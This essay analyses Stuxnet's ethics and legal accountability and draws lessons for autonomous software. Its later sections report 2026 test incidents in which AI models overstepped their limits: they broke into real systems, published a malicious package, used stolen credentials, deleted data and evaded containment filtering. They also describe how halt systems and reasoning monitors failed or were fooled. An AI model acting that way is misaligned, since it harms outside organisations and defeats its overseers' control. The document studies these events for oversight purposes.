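Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, sets out the ethical case for Stuxnet. It broke only centrifuges, which Iran had obtained illegally, and neither hurt nor killed anyone. By contrast, Israel's 1981 air attack on Iraq's nuclear research site dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs and killed eleven soldiers and civilians. Singer quotes George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, who wrote that unless you run exactly 984 Siemens centrifuges, "you have nothing to fear from this worm." Singer admits that a worm on thousands of unrelated computers looks indiscriminate, but argues that this judgment relies on an outdated standard, because Stuxnet's design prevented harm to anything except the target.

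Singer's argument contains some factual errors. Siemens made the controllers, not the centrifuges, and the speed attack required only 33 drives. Singer also applies the limit of three infections to each computer instead of each USB stick, and says the worm basically erased itself in 2012, which it did not. These errors make the safeguards sound stronger than they were. The main claim still holds, because there is no confirmed case of the payload damaging another plant.

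The design of the centrifuges, as well as the code, helped prevent casualties. When a rotor breaks, the casing usually holds the pieces, and because the gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, air tends to leak in before gas leaks out. But neither attack included a check for people nearby. According to Sanger, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Deceiving the control room had therefore given Iran a reason to put staff closer to the machines under attack.

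The comparison with bombing also favours Stuxnet. It makes sense if an air strike was the real alternative, as President Obama feared it might become. But the United States had other means, including sanctions and faulty parts, although the parts had achieved little. Albright and colleagues thought that disrupting Iran's illegal purchases had slowed its programme significantly with minimal harm to others. How restrained Stuxnet looks therefore depends partly on which option would otherwise have been used and how well it would have worked.

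Langner, whom Singer quotes, accepted that the operation could pass for "a textbook example of a 'just war' approach" but feared that it had opened Pandora's box. Obama similarly told aides that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, even under careful limits, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use that to justify their own attacks. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) says that militaries had been carrying out cyber attacks since the 1990s. If so, Stuxnet did not begin the practice, but it did set an example of using code to destroy another country's equipment in peacetime.

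In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay offers a less flattering explanation for the restraint. He argues that the payload avoided a catastrophic breakdown because its makers feared getting caught. This motive matters for what to expect of similar weapons, because attackers who limit damage to stay hidden have less reason to do so once they no longer mind being found. Stuxnet developed in that direction, as its later versions were less stealthy, had a looser target fingerprint and spread more freely.

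## Who answers for decisions fixed before launch

The chain of authority that officials described to Sanger should make it easy to find who decided to release the looser, faster-spreading versions of Stuxnet. President Bush was sceptical of the operation but authorised it for lack of better options. President Obama met its architects in the Situation Room, often over a huge foldout diagram of Iran's nuclear plants. He received an update every few weeks, and certainly after a major attack, and authorised the next step, which was sometimes riskier than anything they had tried before.

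When the worm became public in 2010, an official briefing President Obama could only say that US officials thought the Israelis had modified the code, "and we don't know if we were part of that activity."

### What the presidents approved

Authorising the next step cannot have meant approving each attack, because the code determined when to attack. On Dale Peterson's industrial security blog, a reviewer of Sanger's book guesses that the makers changed the trigger and the attack from time to time, and that the officials meant these changes when they spoke of each major use of the weapon. On this reading, the president approved a version of the code, which then attacked without further orders.

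The dates fit this only partly. About 73 weeks passed between Obama's inauguration and the worm's discovery, so an update every three weeks would mean about 24 meetings. Analysts have recovered three versions from that period. Even if several more are missing, most of the meetings probably did not concern a new version. At the others, the president may have approved infecting another contractor or letting the operation continue. A controller that already held the payload could attack about every 27 days, whatever he had decided at the last meeting.

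The president's approvals probably covered the aim, the general method and the political risk, but whether they covered the rules for spreading is unknown. In Sanger's article, he learns of the spread only after it has happened. The makers may have treated the switch to a more infectious version in March 2010 as a technical matter, although it affected outsiders more than any other choice they made that year. One aide said the administration resisted developing a "grand theory" for a weapon whose possibilities it was still discovering.

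### Did the launchers give up responsibility with control?

The argument for holding Stuxnet's launchers responsible is that they chose the target, wrote the rules, tested the code and released it. The code had no aims of its own, so an attack that followed its rules was their act, just as an explosion is the act of whoever set the timer. The international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias make a similar point in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). They write that autonomy does not make such weapons independent of humans, because humans program and deploy them.

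Others see a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, says blame usually requires that a person was free to decide, knew enough, was capable of making the decision, and could foresee its consequences reasonably well. Stuxnet's makers could not list the sites their worm would reach or step in when it got there. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, add that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system did.

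These facts about Stuxnet are correct, but they are not enough to support the argument. A company that dumps waste in a river can foresee that people downstream will drink the water, even if it cannot name the households. Stuxnet's makers could likewise foresee that a worm released at contractors would infect the contractors' other clients. They could not intervene because of a weapon they had designed and chosen to use, so the question is whether it was reasonable to release something they could not stop.

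The opposing argument also has weaknesses. The tests that officials described concerned centrifuges, not the worm's spread. And "the launchers" were two governments, several agencies, an unknown number of programmers and perhaps a courier who did not know what he was carrying. If an Israeli programmer changed the code without telling the Americans, the president had approved a different version from the one that ran.

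How much of a gap in responsibility remains depends on the harm. The makers intended to break centrifuges. They could foresee that the worm would infect computers elsewhere, though not how many. They must have considered the chance of damaging another factory, or they would hardly have specified two makes of drive. The crashes that led to the worm's discovery were probably a surprise, but any software can contain such a fault. The larger problem in this case is practical, because outsiders cannot tell which person made which decision, and by the briefer's account some insiders couldn't either.

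### A state answers for its agencies

International law separates a state's responsibility from the guilt of individuals. The standard statement of the rules on state responsibility is a set of articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or an intelligence agency, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues argue that this is the right rule for an autonomous weapon fielded by a military cyber command, because it applies no matter who or what carried out the final action.

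Legal writers more often turn to Article 8, which covers people outside the government who act under its direction or control. That test is much harder to meet. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that a rebel force's conduct was not attributable to the United States, even though the United States had financed and equipped the force, chosen its targets and planned its operations.

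If the National Security Agency and Unit 8200 wrote and released Stuxnet, Article 4 makes its attacks the acts of the United States and Israel, even though no officer picked the controller or the time of attack. This would settle only whose acts they were. Iran would also have to show that they broke an obligation, such as the ban on using force, and it would need evidence. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence as strong but find no public record of who authorised the deployment.

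The Netherlands would be a harder case, because under Article 16 a state that helps another to break the law is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. According to *de Volkskrant*, the Dutch services knew they were helping to sabotage the nuclear programme but had not heard of the worm. Lawyers could disagree about whether they knew enough for the Netherlands to be responsible.

### Treating the worm as a subordinate

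Command responsibility applies to individuals. Courts developed it, mainly after the Second World War, to punish officers who let their troops commit crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable if he had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

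Buchan and Tsagourias propose holding commanders responsible for a weapon as they are for a soldier, which no international court has yet done. They acknowledge that nobody used Stuxnet in an armed conflict, so there was no war crime for a commander to prevent. To see how their proposal would work, suppose a state had released the same worm during a war and the speed attack had wrecked a civilian factory's vacuum pumps.

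Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander's control is open to question when the weapon is inside a closed network, citing Stuxnet as the example. Timing adds to the problem, because judges of the International Criminal Court have held that a commander must have had effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen. Stuxnet's makers had full control before release but very little five weeks later. A commander who gave up more control would therefore be harder to convict.

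Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that he could not control, predict or test. That standard is sensible, but it addresses what the commander should have known. A prosecutor would also have to prove control.

The "should have known" standard covers negligence, so officers who knew that the speed attack never checked which plant it was in might be liable for any damage to the factory. The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a stricter test in the Blaškić case. They required information that had actually reached the commander, and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". As far as is known, Stuxnet's reports to its servers contained no information about attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias note that public findings by security companies can also put a commander on notice. From June 2010 the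 makers could learn from such findings that the worm was spreading, but no one reported that it had damaged the wrong plant.

Before launch, a commander should have the weapon tested and limit where and for how long it can act. Afterwards, he should correct or deactivate it. If he cannot reach it because it is in a closed network, Buchan and Tsagourias think he may be legally required to tell the enemy that it is there, as in Langner's joke about a friendly phone call to Natanz.

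Code cannot be guilty of a crime, so it is unclear what crime the commander would have failed to prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might have the required knowledge if it can recognise a situation and its coded consequences. This argument is unconvincing for Stuxnet, which compared numbers with thresholds. They prefer to argue that a wrongful act is enough to make the commander liable, even if whoever committed it is not guilty, as when a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians. But attacking civilian property is a war crime only if somebody does it intentionally. A court might well decide that a false match was an accident and acquit everyone.

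Stuxnet version 0.5 was due to stop contacting its servers nine days before Obama took office in 2009, so he inherited copies that nobody could reach online. Courts have refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and argue that a new commander who learns of a delayed weapon and knows it will result in a crime must try to stop it. They write only about military commanders, so their argument would apply more directly to the generals than to the president.

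### Precautions without a way to cancel

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers in wartime to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though many lawyers regard these rules as binding on all states.

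The duty to cancel an attack depends on someone watching it. Iran reportedly decided to post staff beside its centrifuges, which put more people at risk, and the International Atomic Energy Agency eventually learned of this. But even if Stuxnet's makers had known immediately, they could not have instructed an infected controller to wait.

One could conclude that the duty lapses when cancelling is impossible, but that would reward attackers for building weapons they cannot stop. It makes more sense to require more of them beforehand. They could have the code check more conditions, or limit how long it goes on attacking so that their original judgement does not have to hold for long. The speed attack already counted readings, and it could have counted attacks too. With a limit of four, and at its fastest rate, the last attack would have come after:

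12.9 + (3 × 26.6) = 92.7 days

The makers would have given up some of the damage they wanted, but the president's regular approvals would have meant more, because the attack on each controller would have ended unless somebody decided to deliver the code again.

### Instructions as a form of command

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that instructions fixed in advance can be a form of command. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", people with authority would decide, with expert advice and without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do later. They would first work with the system in simulations and trials. A slow operation could run faster in simulation, so planners could watch months of behaviour in an afternoon. After an incident, investigators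 could compare what the system did with what people had authorised.

Stuxnet's code specified the target, the waiting times and the method, but few officials could have read it, and it did not record who had accepted which risks. A signed directive might have let the briefer tell the president whether anyone had approved the late change. Simulating the spread would also have forced planners to ask how many computers a worm might reach when each USB stick can infect three.

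The comparison with medicine is weakest when circumstances change. If a new treatment appears after a patient has signed, a doctor or relative can ask what the patient would have wanted. Stuxnet had nobody in that position. Officials complained to Sanger that the worm had failed to detect its new surroundings. Their account of the leak is doubtful, but the complaint applies to any code with fixed instructions, which responds only to changes its makers anticipated. The valve attack's own checks would have kept it from starting after Iran rearranged its cascades, but neither attack had a check that would have detected the staff Iran put next to the machines.

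Patients also accept risks for themselves, while Stuxnet's makers imposed risks on people who had not agreed to them. Devitt offers a method but no specific legal limits, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for it. Stuxnet's behaviour on a controller was probably predictable enough, but its route through other people's computers was not.

### What Congress was told

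A directive does little for accountability if only the people who signed it can read it. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the deployment and assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would describe the scope of the target and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted summary.

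The paper compares oversight bodies in six countries and finds that most could not lawfully receive such a notice.

| Country | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| United States | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| India | The committee has no right to classified operational briefings |
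| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France | The law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations altogether |

Malik and colleagues recommend building on Canada's law, under which a minister who blocks a review must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Their comparison omits Israel, where the same question arises if Israel helped create Stuxnet, as is usually believed.

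The paper states that no congressional committee was briefed before Stuxnet was deployed, and cites Sanger's book. Sanger's article, adapted from that book, does not mention Congress. American law makes the claim doubtful, at least if the operation counted as covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (2009), in force at the time, required a written presidential finding, which the president had to report to the intelligence committees before the operation began. In extraordinary circumstances, he could limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees later and explain why.

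The finding also had to state whether outsiders would take a significant part, which should have covered Israel. The president had to report any significant change, and a much more infectious version of the code was arguably a significant change. But if American officials did not know who had changed the code, they could hardly have reported the change in advance.

These rules did not cover "traditional" military activities. The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, and General Cartwright came from a military command, so the administration could have classed some of the work as military. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department generally tells Congress about secret military operations after they have begun. Malik and colleagues say that military cyber operations now require only a quarterly briefing, but they overlook a 2017 law that requires written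 notice of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours. Both requirements came after Stuxnet.

Press reports suggest that some leaders knew something. The Nation's *Shaking Up Pandora's Box in Iran* quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh's 2008 report that Congress had agreed in late 2007 to fund covert operations against Iran, for which Bush had sought up to $400 million under a presidential finding. Zenko (2012), in *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge*, describes a finding from spring 2008 that included interfering with the power supply to nuclear facilities, which can involve tampering with computer code. Neither report mentions a worm, and the 2008 finding could not have authorised the release of version 0.5, which was already in circulation by November 2007.

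The complaints lawmakers made in 2012 are weaker evidence than they seem. Senator John McCain said the White House "never" briefed lawmakers on the attack, according to AFP's *US senator slams White House over cyber leaks* (2012), but he was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, not one of the eight congressional leaders. Dan Lungren, who told a hearing that he had never received the level of detail in Sanger's article, chaired a homeland security subcommittee.

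Senator Dianne Feinstein had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee since 2009, yet she said of Sanger's account, "You learn more from the book than I did as chairman," according to HeraldNet's *Feinstein’s criticism of leaks bipartisan* (2012). Her remark implies that she had learned something as chairman, though not necessarily before an attack. emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* points out that she was not yet among the congressional leaders when the programme began, and that Israel had no duty to brief Congress about anything it did alone.

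The paper's claim is therefore unproven. Most likely, a few leaders heard about a broad programme but very little about how the worm chose its targets or spread. They would have learned more from a 72-hour notice that described side effects, although existing law requires earlier notice for covert action.

Presidential control over individual operations appears to have loosened since then. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) reports that a finding signed by President Trump in 2018 lets the agency carry out covert cyber operations with less prior approval. A committee learns less from reading a broad finding than a narrow one.

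After Sanger's article, two US attorneys led the official inquiry into the leak, and FBI agents interviewed government officials (The Washington Times, 2013). General Cartwright later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him in January 2017. Neither government has published any inquiry into who made the late change to the code.

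## What Stuxnet shows about later software that acts unsupervised

Even without an official inquiry, Stuxnet can serve as a precedent for other software that acts out of its makers' reach. The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker who cannot reach a target has to leave decisions to the code.
2. Sooner or later the code meets conditions that its makers did not foresee.
3. If they cannot recall it, it goes on making the same mistake.
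4. Nobody should therefore launch such code without limits that still work after its makers have lost contact with it.

Stuxnet broadly fits the first three steps. Its makers chose the target and method in advance, the worm infected more computers than they probably expected, and they had no quick way to stop an infected controller. But one case cannot show whether unsupervised code usually follows these steps. Three other cases help test the argument: Fast16, sabotage malware that seems to be older than Stuxnet; NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017; and the AI models that broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

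### Fast16 and the claim that Stuxnet came first

In April 2026, research by the security company SentinelOne revealed Fast16, which falsified simulations of explosions. In June, Fountain (2026) told American radio listeners in *Researchers find malware* that Fast16 was probably meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme.

How much older Fast16 is than Stuxnet depends on which Stuxnet date one uses. infosecge's *fast16* gives its build time stamp as 30 August 2005. That is 65 days before Stuxnet's command servers were registered, a little over two years before the first known Stuxnet sample, and not quite five years before the worm's discovery. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* puts the gap at half a decade or more, which is slightly too long even counting from the discovery. Time stamps can mislead, as those inside version 0.5 of Stuxnet do, but SecurityWeek's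 *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that Fast16 was used in an attack in 2005, which fits the stamp. Fast16 was therefore probably finished first, though work on the two may have overlapped.

The same article mentions that leaked National Security Agency tools refer to Fast16, and that there is evidence the United States may have developed it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin". If so, Stuxnet and Fast16 are weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be, because one government may have used the same approach twice.

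Fast16 spread across networks by itself and altered the results of certain programs while they ran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a follow-up by another researcher, quotes the finding that Fast16 "selectively targets high-precision calculation software". Spreading may also have helped hide the sabotage. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a clean computer would have got a different answer. Security Affairs' *Fast16* quotes SentinelOne's report on the chance that another calculation "would diverge from the corrupted output". If Fast16 had infected both computers, both would have given the same wrong answer.

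Stuxnet remains the earliest known code to damage machinery directly. Fast16 could do physical harm only if engineers trusted a false result and built something from it, so they had a chance to notice the error in a physical test. Nobody at Natanz had a similar chance before Stuxnet's command to a drive changed the rotor's speed.

Fast16 supports the first step of the argument because its makers also wrote rules for recognising a target and left the code to apply them. It adds little to the second and third steps. No published account describes Fast16 damaging the wrong project or its makers trying to withdraw it, but almost nothing is known about where it went. A sample had been on VirusTotal since 2016 but had attracted little notice.

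Analysts are more likely to find malware that spreads widely than malware that does its work quietly and disappears. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent those that went wrong, and nobody can use them to estimate how often unsupervised code fails.

### Why attackers leave decisions to software

The first step, that an air gap forces an attacker to delegate, holds for Natanz only if the attacker had already decided to use code. A saboteur inside the plant could have damaged centrifuges by hand, and the CIA had tried sabotage with faulty parts. Stuxnet's makers chose a method that ruled out supervision, presumably because they expected it to do more damage at less risk to their agents.

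NotPetya shows that attackers also delegate to software when nothing forces them to. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Because the program's users were online, the attackers could have examined each victim before doing any damage, as many criminal groups do. Instead they let NotPetya copy itself through company networks and make the data on each computer unusable, which was much faster than breaking into companies one at a time.

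AI agents could make delegation more attractive. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps, such as running a program or searching a network. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI might change each.

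Defenders arguably benefit from being able to observe their own networks and from the time an attack takes. Both give an attacker a reason to delegate decisions to software. An agent that needs no instructions from outside produces less traffic that somebody may notice. It can also keep working while a human team would be asleep or waiting for approval. The reason to delegate is stronger behind an air gap, because no instructions can get through.

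An agent could also reduce how much an attacker has to know beforehand. Stuxnet's makers spent months mapping the controllers at Natanz, and the valve attack no longer matched the plant once Iran rearranged its cascades. A capable agent might read the plant's documents, work out the new arrangement and change the attack to fit.

That freedom would make its behaviour harder to predict. Jason Healey, who had called Stuxnet the first autonomous weapon, and two colleagues collected 48 propositions about cyber conflict, which Lohn also considers. Two of these are that command and control is difficult and that the effects of cyber capabilities are hard to predict. An agent working alone eases the first problem for the attacker but probably worsens the second. It might mistake a supplier's network for the plant's or choose a method that does more damage than its makers wanted, and it could not check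 with them first.

Lohn sorts possible AI progress into five levels. The first level above the status quo is "reliable and independent", and expertise comes only at the next. This order makes sense for software that works without contact with its operators, where a reliable agent of modest ability may be more useful than a brilliant one that fails unpredictably.

However, attackers may not wait for agents to become reliable. One argument for an offensive advantage that Lohn examines is that defence requires reliability. A hospital cannot use a defensive agent that occasionally shuts down the wrong server, but a criminal may be satisfied with an agent that fails on nine networks and succeeds on the tenth, even though the nine organisations also have to clean up afterwards. Expected errors would therefore deter a careful state more than a careless one. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary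 and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

### Models that misjudged where they were

Stuxnet spread through a steel company's contacts, apparently without any fault in its code. This fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly linked systems can fail badly even when each part works as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the theory to AI.

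The AI incidents of 2026 had a different cause. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

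| Model | How it read its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described them as a simulation | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials from an affected system to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Tested them and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real |
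| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet assessed in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The Opus 4.7 case is the one most like a false match by Stuxnet. The real company had a name like the fictional target's and could be reached from the test network, and that was enough for the model to attack it. Version 0.5 of Stuxnet also relied on names, but it required the right number of valves and sensors too, and then monitored the gas for weeks. Weak conditions for choosing a target are dangerous whether a programmer writes them in advance or a model supplies them during the task.

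The Mythos 5 case is harder to compare with Stuxnet. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three of the cases and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief because it gave them a reason to continue.

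Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the model from chosen points in the record, with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to new copies of the model, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to take that evidence as a sign of a real system.

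Stuxnet could not have made this kind of mistake, because it compared a configuration with a list, and the result did not depend on how many days it had already spent counting. But it checked too few things, so a vacuum-pump factory might have passed. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence and gave it too little weight. More sensors or better information would help with Stuxnet's problem but might do little about Mythos 5's.

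The incidents happened in hacking tests, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, so they do not show that AI models misjudge their surroundings in ordinary use. Some blame belongs to the people who set up the tests, because the instructions did not list which systems the model could attack. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

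Other incidents suggest that the problem went beyond a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By August every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

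In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Even the lower rate would be far too high for a weapon. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the test was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to real systems.

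The second step therefore still holds, in a slightly different form. Code working alone may meet conditions that its makers did not foresee, and a model may also misread conditions that its makers could have described.

### NotPetya and the time available for recall

In the third step, the harm lasts because nobody can withdraw the code. NotPetya did its harm so quickly that being able to withdraw it would have made little difference. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate that it caused $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Stuxnet reached more than twice as many countries without any confirmed damage to machinery outside Iran, so the number of countries reached is a poor measure of harm.

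Stuxnet and NotPetya differed mainly in what triggered them. Stuxnet's payload left machinery alone unless it found the right controllers and drives. NotPetya had no comparably narrow condition and destroyed data on ordinary office computers. If Stuxnet had damaged every computer it infected, the losses would have been much closer to NotPetya's estimated $10 billion. The comparison is rough because that estimate covers all victims, including those in Ukraine whom the attackers presumably meant to hit.

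NotPetya did most of its damage within hours. A recall order that worked perfectly the next morning would have stopped some further spread, but it could not have restored the data. At Natanz, the attackers had almost two weeks between infecting a controller and the first attack. That was plenty of time to change their minds, but they had no connection to the controller through which to cancel the attack.

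Recall is therefore useful only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

Stuxnet's makers could neither notice a problem nor stop the software, because no message could cross the air gap in either direction. NotPetya did its damage so quickly that there was very little time to do either. Its makers also may not have seen the worldwide damage as an error. If they accepted it in advance, they would not have used a recall function even if they had one. There is a similar but weaker doubt about Stuxnet, because officials blamed its spread on a programming error that the infection logs make unlikely.

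### What it takes to stop an AI model

OpenAI had trouble stopping one of its research models on 20 September 2026. The model, in a restricted training environment, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

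In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how. Other models read the working model's reasoning and actions, and if they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to the halt system. A model must repeatedly request computing power as it works, and the system refuses the job's next request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions remain valid until they expire.

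Applied to the September incident, the figures are:

15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes, as it happened

15 + 3 + 0.6 = 18.6 minutes, with a 35-second stop after the acknowledgement

Most of the remaining time is spent noticing the problem. Stopping the model instantly would save only half a minute more, while a monitor that raised the alarm in five minutes would save ten minutes.

The halt system also fails closed, meaning that it refuses all requests if it breaks down or if anyone switches it off or tampers with it. Stuxnet did the opposite, since a controller that lost all contact with the outside went on attacking. Its makers could hardly have used a rule like OpenAI's, because a payload that needed fresh permission from outside before each attack would never have attacked anything behind an air gap.

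Supervision of this sort takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much as running the monitored models. Supervision also depends on information that the monitored system cannot distort. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares proposals for AI with the emergency systems that have long shut down refineries and chemical plants when they detect a hazard. Stuxnet's valve attack defeated checks of this kind by replaying recorded readings.

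Anthropic found a similar weakness in some of its own monitors. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Nothing suggests that the model meant to mislead them, but a monitor that relies on a model's account of its surroundings can repeat the model's mistake. In tests, other monitors, which watch actions live and block them, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incident.

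Halting a model does not undo what it has done, either. Fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published. Cutting off the model's computing power at that point would have prevented its next step, but the package would have stayed on all fifteen until somebody removed it. Similarly, cleaning a Windows computer at Natanz would not have removed the payload from the controller. The halt system covers a model's output, but full recall also requires finding and removing whatever the model has left on other people's machines.

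### Where the comparison with Stuxnet fails

Stuxnet followed fixed rules, so an analyst can calculate the shortest wait before an attack without running the code. No one can calculate an AI agent's behavior like this, so its developers can only run it many times and count how often it does something. Anthropic got figures such as 80 and 30 percent this way. These figures may not hold in settings the tests left out, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

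Investigators know more about what the AI models did than anyone outside Iran knows about Stuxnet's attacks. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and left detailed transcripts, but finding the incidents in them still took a long time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer reading, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four.

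Stuxnet also learned nothing and could not take account of staff standing beside the centrifuges, though an agent might. The internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the systems were real, without a fixed check that required it to. This kind of judgement could make an agent safer than a worm in a situation nobody planned for. But when Anthropic restarted the same run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

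The biggest advantage people have in controlling AI agents, compared with Stuxnet, is where the software runs. Stuxnet ran on its victims' computers and needed nothing from its makers. A leading AI model normally runs in a data centre, whose operator can cut it off. An agent sent against an air-gapped plant would lose its connection to the data centre, so it would have to carry a copy of the model with it.

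The model's size then becomes a problem for the attacker. A model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 5 gigabytes if each parameter needs half a byte. That is roughly 10,000 times the size of Stuxnet, though it still fits on a USB stick. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs specialised processors that few industrial plants own. For now, an attacker would have to choose between a strong agent that somebody can disconnect and a weaker one that can't be disconnected but would probably make more mistakes.

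This protection may not last. Small models are improving, and Lohn's review allows for a future in which capable models and agents have spread beyond anyone's control. If people can download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer cannot shut those copies down. OpenAI's system covers only OpenAI's own research jobs, though the company says it has other ways of shutting down its public services.

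Unlike Stuxnet's makers, Anthropic and OpenAI did not want their models to enter anyone's systems, and both had good reason to stop them as soon as they knew. Stuxnet's makers decided to continue the attack when the worm became public. A system for halting software works best for people who expect to want to use it. Stuxnet is therefore a closer precedent for a state that sends an agent into an enemy's network than for a laboratory whose test goes wrong.

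### Limits that work without contact

The fourth step calls for limits that work by themselves, and Stuxnet had several. The target fingerprint did the most to protect outsiders, as the comparison with NotPetya suggests, and the limits on spreading did much less. A limit helps only if it restricts the harm people are worried about, and Stuxnet's makers restricted damage to machinery much more tightly than they restricted infections.

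Anthropic's tests were supposed to limit the model mainly by isolating it from the internet. A working network block stops a model whatever it concludes about its surroundings. The instructions also told the model that it had no internet access, but this was a weak backup. Once the isolation failed, the false statement probably made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as imitations.

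Some developers now accept a version of the fourth step for their own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does). The company describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also covers sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring, so the company does not rely on a halt system alone. These measures apply to models on hardware that the developer controls, and nobody outside a secret operation could check whether a state had adopted them.

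A state might also reject the fourth step openly. If the alternative to Stuxnet was an air strike, a worm with imperfect limits could have been the less harmful choice. The precedent doesn't refute this argument, but it does undermine the excuse that better limits were impossible, because a cap on attacks per controller or on the length of an infection chain would not have needed an outside connection.

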